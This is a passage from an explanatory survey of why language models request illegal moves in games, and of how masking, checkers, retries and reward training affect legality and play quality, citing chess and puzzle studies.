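The last row describes a model that always repeats its first choice, as happens with a clean retry under greedy decoding. Allowing retries doesn't help in that case.

The usual illegal rate hardly reflects this difference. With independent errors, 1.0% of all requests are illegal. When half of the retries fail, the rate rises only to 1.7%, because retries are a small share of all requests, but 2,500 times as many turns are forfeited. A study should therefore report separate illegal rates for first requests and retries.

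*TALES* offers some evidence that extra attempts do little for models that repeat themselves. Across seven models, those with more repeat failures in the easier games tended to gain less when the step limit in the hardest games rose from 100 to 300 (a rank correlation of −0.82). The correlation was much weaker for references to missing objects (−0.39). Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

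Liu and colleagues' chess tournament suggests that dependent errors matter in board games too. In Blitz games without a list of legal moves, 18.4% of GPT-4.1's requests were illegal, and a model forfeited after six failures in a row. If illegal requests were independent, they would cause a forfeit in only about 0.16% of 40-turn games. GPT-4.1 forfeited 34 of 106 games (32%). Unreadable replies also count towards a forfeit, but independent errors would produce that many forfeits only if the model failed on about 46% of all its requests.

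These runs of errors may come from the positions rather than the refusals. Some positions are much harder than others, and a model that can't find a legal move on its first attempt may have the same difficulty on the next five. A researcher could separate the two causes by presenting the same positions several times in fresh conversations, with random sampling. If fresh attempts fail as often as retries, the position explains the errors, but if retries fail more often, the earlier failed attempt or the error message is making the model worse.

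## What removing illegal requests shows about their cause

Researchers can remove illegal requests by blocking them or by training the model not to make them, whereas a retry lets the model make another. They can then see how well the model plays. If it plays well without illegal requests, the problem was in selecting the move or writing it down. If it still plays badly, it lacks something more basic, such as a correct picture of the position or a plan.

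### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action masking | Every action is legal, if the program has the right legal action set | Needs control over the model's output, and can distort its choice |
| Choosing by number | Every number on the list stands for a legal action | Needs a legal list on every turn, and hides slips |
| A checker that rejects and asks again | No illegal action reaches the game, if the checker is right | Extra requests, and possibly no legal one before the limit |
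| Training with a penalty | Nothing, though illegal requests should become rarer | Computing time and a well-designed reward |

Action masking works on the model's probabilities. If the model gives action a the probability p(a), the mask sets the probability of every action outside A(s) to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(a) = p(a) / (sum of p(b) over all legal actions b)

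Most moves take several tokens, so in practice the program applies the mask at each token, allowing only those that can still lead to a legal move. This technique, constrained decoding, can distort the model's choice. Suppose that White can no longer castle with `e1g1`, as in the earlier case, and that the only legal moves are `e1d1` and `e2e4`. Suppose also that the model starts with `e1` 90% of the time, and then continues with `g1` 99% of the time.

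| Move | No mask | Mask on whole moves | Mask on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `e1g1` (illegal) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| `e1d1` | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| `e2e4` | 10% | 92% | 10% |

The token mask lets the model write `e1` and then allows only `d1`, so a habitual attempt to castle becomes a king move to which the model gave little probability. Bad play under a token mask is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the game. Masking also guarantees an illegal rate of zero, so a researcher who wants to study the errors has to record how much probability the mask removed.

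Choosing by number hides some slips, as discussed earlier, and a number that isn't on the list is still an illegal request.

A checker lets the model answer freely, tests the move and prompts the model again if the move is illegal. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same probabilities, the accepted moves would have the same distribution as moves chosen under the whole-move mask. With an illegal rate of r, the model would need an average of 1 / (1 − r) attempts per turn, or about 1.5 for a rate of 32%. In practice, checkers usually add a warning, which changes the prompt, and errors after a rejection are often not independent of earlier ones.

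A penalty for illegal moves is applied before the game, during reinforcement learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the small model Gemma 2 2B on simple two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each legal action was a single token, and the model was penalized for any other output. The harness also left illegal turns out of both players' histories, so the model could not copy them later. The researchers chose not to use constrained decoding and relied on instructions and the penalty.

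### How good the replacement moves are

When a remedy stops a model from requesting illegal moves, the quality of the moves that replace those requests is evidence of what caused them. The model probably understood the positions if the replacements are about as good as its other moves, and probably didn't if they are no better than random. Bad play overall is less informative by itself, because the model may also play its ordinary legal moves badly.

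In chess experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding a list of legal moves raised both the share of legal moves and the share of top-three moves for most models. Dividing the increase in top-three moves by the increase in legal moves gives a rough estimate of what fraction of the extra legal moves were good.

| Model, in Blitz mode | Increase in legal moves | Increase in top-three moves | Extra legal moves in the top three |
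|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4 points | 11.3 points | 13% |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 54.8 points | 7.5 points | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.2 points | 7.9 points | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 25.6 points | 7.9 points | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.7 points | 9.8 points | 33% |

On their extra legal moves, the two small models did no better than a player moving at random (14.8%), so the list made their moves legal but they had little ability to choose among them. The three larger models did roughly twice as well as chance, which suggests they had some ability to choose well in positions where they would otherwise have requested an illegal move.

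The estimate assumes that the list leaves all other moves unchanged, which is false for GPT-4.1, whose share of top moves fell. A checker would give a cleaner estimate because the prompt stays the same until the model makes an error.

### Checkers that the model wrote itself

Lou and colleagues cite a chess competition on the data-science platform Kaggle in which 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses were due to illegal moves. The figure doesn't show how good the model's position was when those games ended, so the model could already have been losing some of them.

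Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own remedy. For each game, it wrote two functions in the programming language Python, one to propose a legal action and one to judge whether an action is legal. It then improved them in rounds:

1. A program played the game using the proposed actions, in ten parallel runs of up to 1,000 steps, and stopped a run at the first illegal action or crash.
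2. It collected up to five of the failed steps, with their error messages.
3. The model revised the code. If the judging function had accepted an illegal action, the model revised both functions. If that function had correctly rejected the action, the model revised only the proposing one.
4. The process continued until every action was legal or time ran out.

The code took 14.5 rounds to finish on average, and 64 for chess. In new test runs with the finished code, every move was legal in all 145 games, including those without a list of legal moves to copy from.

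They then used the code to check Gemini 2.5 Flash's moves during play. When the code rejected a move, the harness prompted Flash again with a warning. Across 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each, Flash with the checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Against Flash without a checker, the version with the checker won 64.8%.

The match between the two copies of Flash is the better test, because only the checker differed. It shows that avoiding illegal moves led to many more wins. But Lou and colleagues do not report how many matches ended because the opponent made an illegal move. The checker may have helped Flash mainly by keeping it in the game until its opponent made one, so the result doesn't show that Flash's strategy was as good as Pro's.

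The table shows rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, for some of the 16 one-player games. Each game had 20 matches.

| Game | Legal, no checker | Legal, with checker | Reward, no checker | Reward, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100.0% | 0.637 | 0.686 |
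| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Lights Out | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.730 | 0.840 |
| Bandit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.398 | 0.208 |

Across all 16 games, the average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745. Peg Jump and Rush Hour account for two-thirds of the net gain. In Lights Out and Bandit, the reward changed by 0.11 and 0.19 although legality barely changed, so differences of that size may be chance. The gains in Peg Jump and Rush Hour are much larger, and the model evidently could play well once it stopped making illegal moves.

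With the checker in place, the legal rate was still below 100% in seven of the 16 games, although the checker's code had passed its tests. Those tests used actions that the code itself proposed, and a language model may request stranger ones that the code wrongly accepts. A limit on retries could also have let illegal moves through.

### Writing a rule and keeping it

Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only three rounds to write working code for Rush Hour and the fifteen puzzle, yet 15–18% of its own moves in those games were illegal. Ignorance of the rules is therefore unlikely to explain most of those errors.

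A program carries out the same steps in the same order on every turn, while the model has to read the board and apply the rules again each time as it looks for a good move. Its errors may be like the mistakes many people make when they do long multiplication by hand, even though they can explain the method. The result doesn't show which part went wrong. The model might have misread the board, failed to check a rule or repeated a familiar pattern.

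Chess is weaker evidence because the model received 64 rounds of feedback on which moves were illegal. The final code may therefore contain rules that the model did not know or had misunderstood at first. In some rounds, the model probably fixed ordinary programming errors instead.

The finding also differs from the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues measured within single replies. Gemini wrote its code before the match, and while playing, it may never have thought of the rule it broke.

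### A checker that also judges the move

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested two checkers with much weaker models. The models had up to ten attempts at each of 600 positions from 300 chess puzzles in which one side can force checkmate within three moves. One checker rejected illegal moves, and the other rejected moves that did not bring checkmate closer. After a rejection, the model received an explanation and tried again. For comparison, Tang also gave the models ten attempts without feedback.

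The table shows how often each model found at least one legal move and how often it found a correct one. RedPajama and OpenLLaMA are general models, while ChessGPT is RedPajama with extra training on chess text.

| Model | Legal: one attempt | Legal: ten, no feedback | Legal: ten, with feedback | Correct: one attempt | Correct: ten, no feedback | Correct: ten, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
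| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 50.8% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5% | 51.5% | 81.3% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |

If RedPajama's attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one legal move in about 88% of positions (1 − 0.807¹⁰). The actual figure without feedback was 50.8%, so the model's errors were probably concentrated in certain positions. Feedback made a large difference, which suggests the model could use information about why a move had failed.

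The increase in correct moves is little evidence that the model can distinguish good moves from bad ones. The second checker tests whether each move is correct, so the model can keep guessing until one is accepted. In a position with 40 legal moves and one correct answer, a player who tried ten different legal moves at random would find the answer 25% of the time. RedPajama's moves became legal, but it found a correct one in only 21.2% of positions.

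For ChessGPT-Base, ten attempts with feedback produced far fewer correct moves than ten without. This fits the earlier finding that leaving a failed attempt in the conversation can lead the model to make similar errors. Tang suggests that feedback helps less when a model has already learned some of the information the checker provides.

### Legal moves without progress

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, found a case in the 8-puzzle where supplying the legal moves did not help at all. The puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. The hardest starting positions need 31 moves.

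Four models each attempted 50 puzzles by writing out a complete solution. A program carried out the moves and stopped at the first illegal one. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt demonstrated a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle under any prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. The last two models failed mainly because of illegal moves.

Models then had up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed, starting from the last legal position. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68% when it received an explanation of the error and the length of the shortest solution. It averaged about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini reached at most 18%, and they reached it even without an explanation of the error, so most of their gain probably came from extra attempts and saved progress.

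In the last experiment, a validator gave the model a list of legal moves, along with the board and the model's previous move. The model chose one move at a time, up to a limit of 50. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92%. GPT-5-mini reached the limit in 68% of its runs. It made about 47 legal moves per puzzle but reduced the tiles' total distance from their places by only about six steps.

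Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models cannot plan well even when they no longer have to work out which moves are legal. The result supports this, but the experiment also greatly changed how the models answered. They had previously written a whole solution, but now each move was a separate request and the reply could contain only a number. A reasoning model could still think before it replied, but it no longer had its plan at the next request.

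The models also could not see which positions they had already visited, although returning to one ended the run. Their only instruction about this was not to undo the previous move. A player can slide three tiles around one corner of the board and return to the same position after 12 moves without undoing a move. The researchers do not report how many loops were of this longer kind. A fair control would be to request one move at a time without listing the legal moves.

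### Why the two results are compatible

Lou and colleagues' checker succeeded and Schepanowski and Ling's validator failed, but the two studies got much the same results on sliding puzzles. Lou and colleagues tested a larger version, with 15 tiles. Their checker made nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's moves in it legal but hardly raised its reward. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning made no illegal moves in this puzzle even without a checker, yet its reward was only 0.183.

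The difference comes largely from how much a legal move helps the player. In a sliding puzzle, the player always has two to four legal moves and can undo any of them, so a player can move legally forever without getting closer to the goal. Under the usual rules of peg puzzles like Peg Jump, each jump removes a peg, so a player who keeps finding legal moves makes at least some progress. In a two-player game, avoiding a single illegal move may keep a player from losing.

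Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that played the one-player games without using a language model. Its program for the fifteen puzzle earned a reward of 0.597, more than three times what the model achieved when the checker kept its moves legal. Across the 16 games, the programs averaged 0.870, slightly above GPT-5.2 with high reasoning at 0.844. The model could therefore write a program that combined legal moves with a useful method for the puzzle, although it did not carry out that method in its own play.

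Removing illegal moves seems to help when the model has a workable plan that an illegal move would otherwise cut short. Schepanowski and Ling's feedback experiment fits this account. After an illegal move, the program kept all the legal moves before it and let the model plan the rest of the solution at once. GPT-5-Thinking solved many more puzzles this way, though it also had extra attempts and a hint.

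### Training with rewards

Training changes the model itself, so it can show whether practice corrects the cause of illegal requests. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to play tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent, and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program. A result of 0 against the search program is about as good as possible, since perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

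Those results come from training with the legal actions listed in the prompt. Without this list, the average result after training was only 0.45. The prompt still showed the board, with a 0 on every free square, so the model could have read the legal moves from it. The researchers conclude that the model has trouble identifying the appropriate actions by itself. But they do not report how often this model requested illegal moves, so the lower result could also come from weaker legal moves.

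The paper reports that a 5-point penalty for replies with no valid action was enough to get valid actions early in training. But as written, the reward formula applies the penalty only to actions outside the full set of nine squares. It would penalize an unreadable reply but not a request for an occupied square, so the penalty may have reduced unreadable replies more than illegal requests.

Liu and colleagues rewarded legality more directly when they trained their Qwen3-8B model with reinforcement learning. A reply earned 0.1 for the right format, another 0.3 for a legal move and another 0.6 for a top-three move. The training used 56,000 chess positions and took about 60 hours on eight high-end processors.

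| Version of Qwen3-8B | Legal, no list | Top three, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8% | 2.1% | 96.2% | 13.4% |
| After training on examples | 66.3% | 13.3% | 96.9% | 23.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 20.2% | 92.9% | 40.2% |

Legality was never the model's main problem when the legal moves were listed. Training still tripled the share of its moves that ranked in the top three in that setting, so the original model's main weakness was telling good moves from bad ones.

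Even after training, 30.7% of the model's requests in tournament games were illegal without the list of legal moves, compared with 0.2% with it. The training positions that Liu and colleagues show include a list, so the model may have learned to depend on one.

Another of their tests, which asked the model to give every legal move for one piece, suggests that reinforcement learning did more to teach the model to choose legal moves than to teach it the rules. During reinforcement learning, the share of its answers that were correct hardly changed (51.9% to 52.6%), and the share of legal moves it found rose only from 45.3% to 50.1%. Meanwhile, the share of its chosen moves that were legal when it had no list rose by 21 percentage points. The model may have learned to prefer kinds of moves that are usually legal. This reading is tentative because the test had only 200 questions, in a format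 the model had not practised.

The design of the reward also mattered. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top-three moves, training collapsed, probably because the model earned a reward too rarely. When they instead graded every legal move by its rank, the model made legal moves 84.0% of the time without a list, but only 10.8% of its moves were in the top three, fewer than before reinforcement learning. Although that version trained on only 10,000 examples, it shows that a model can learn to make legal moves much more reliably without becoming a better player. A separate reward for legality is not always necessary. Tang describes C1-4B, a 2026 model that was rewarded only for the best move during reinforcement learning and found the right first move in 48.1% of its test puzzles.

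Training may not carry over to different types of positions, and it doesn't guarantee legal moves during play. Tang trained small networks of 25 million parameters to predict the best move, without penalizing illegal ones. A network trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves in 98.5% of new puzzle positions. One trained on positions from ordinary games between chess programs made legal moves in only 28.3% of them. Tang attributes the gap to the type of position, but the second network was also trained on only about 1/240 as many positions, which could explain much of it.
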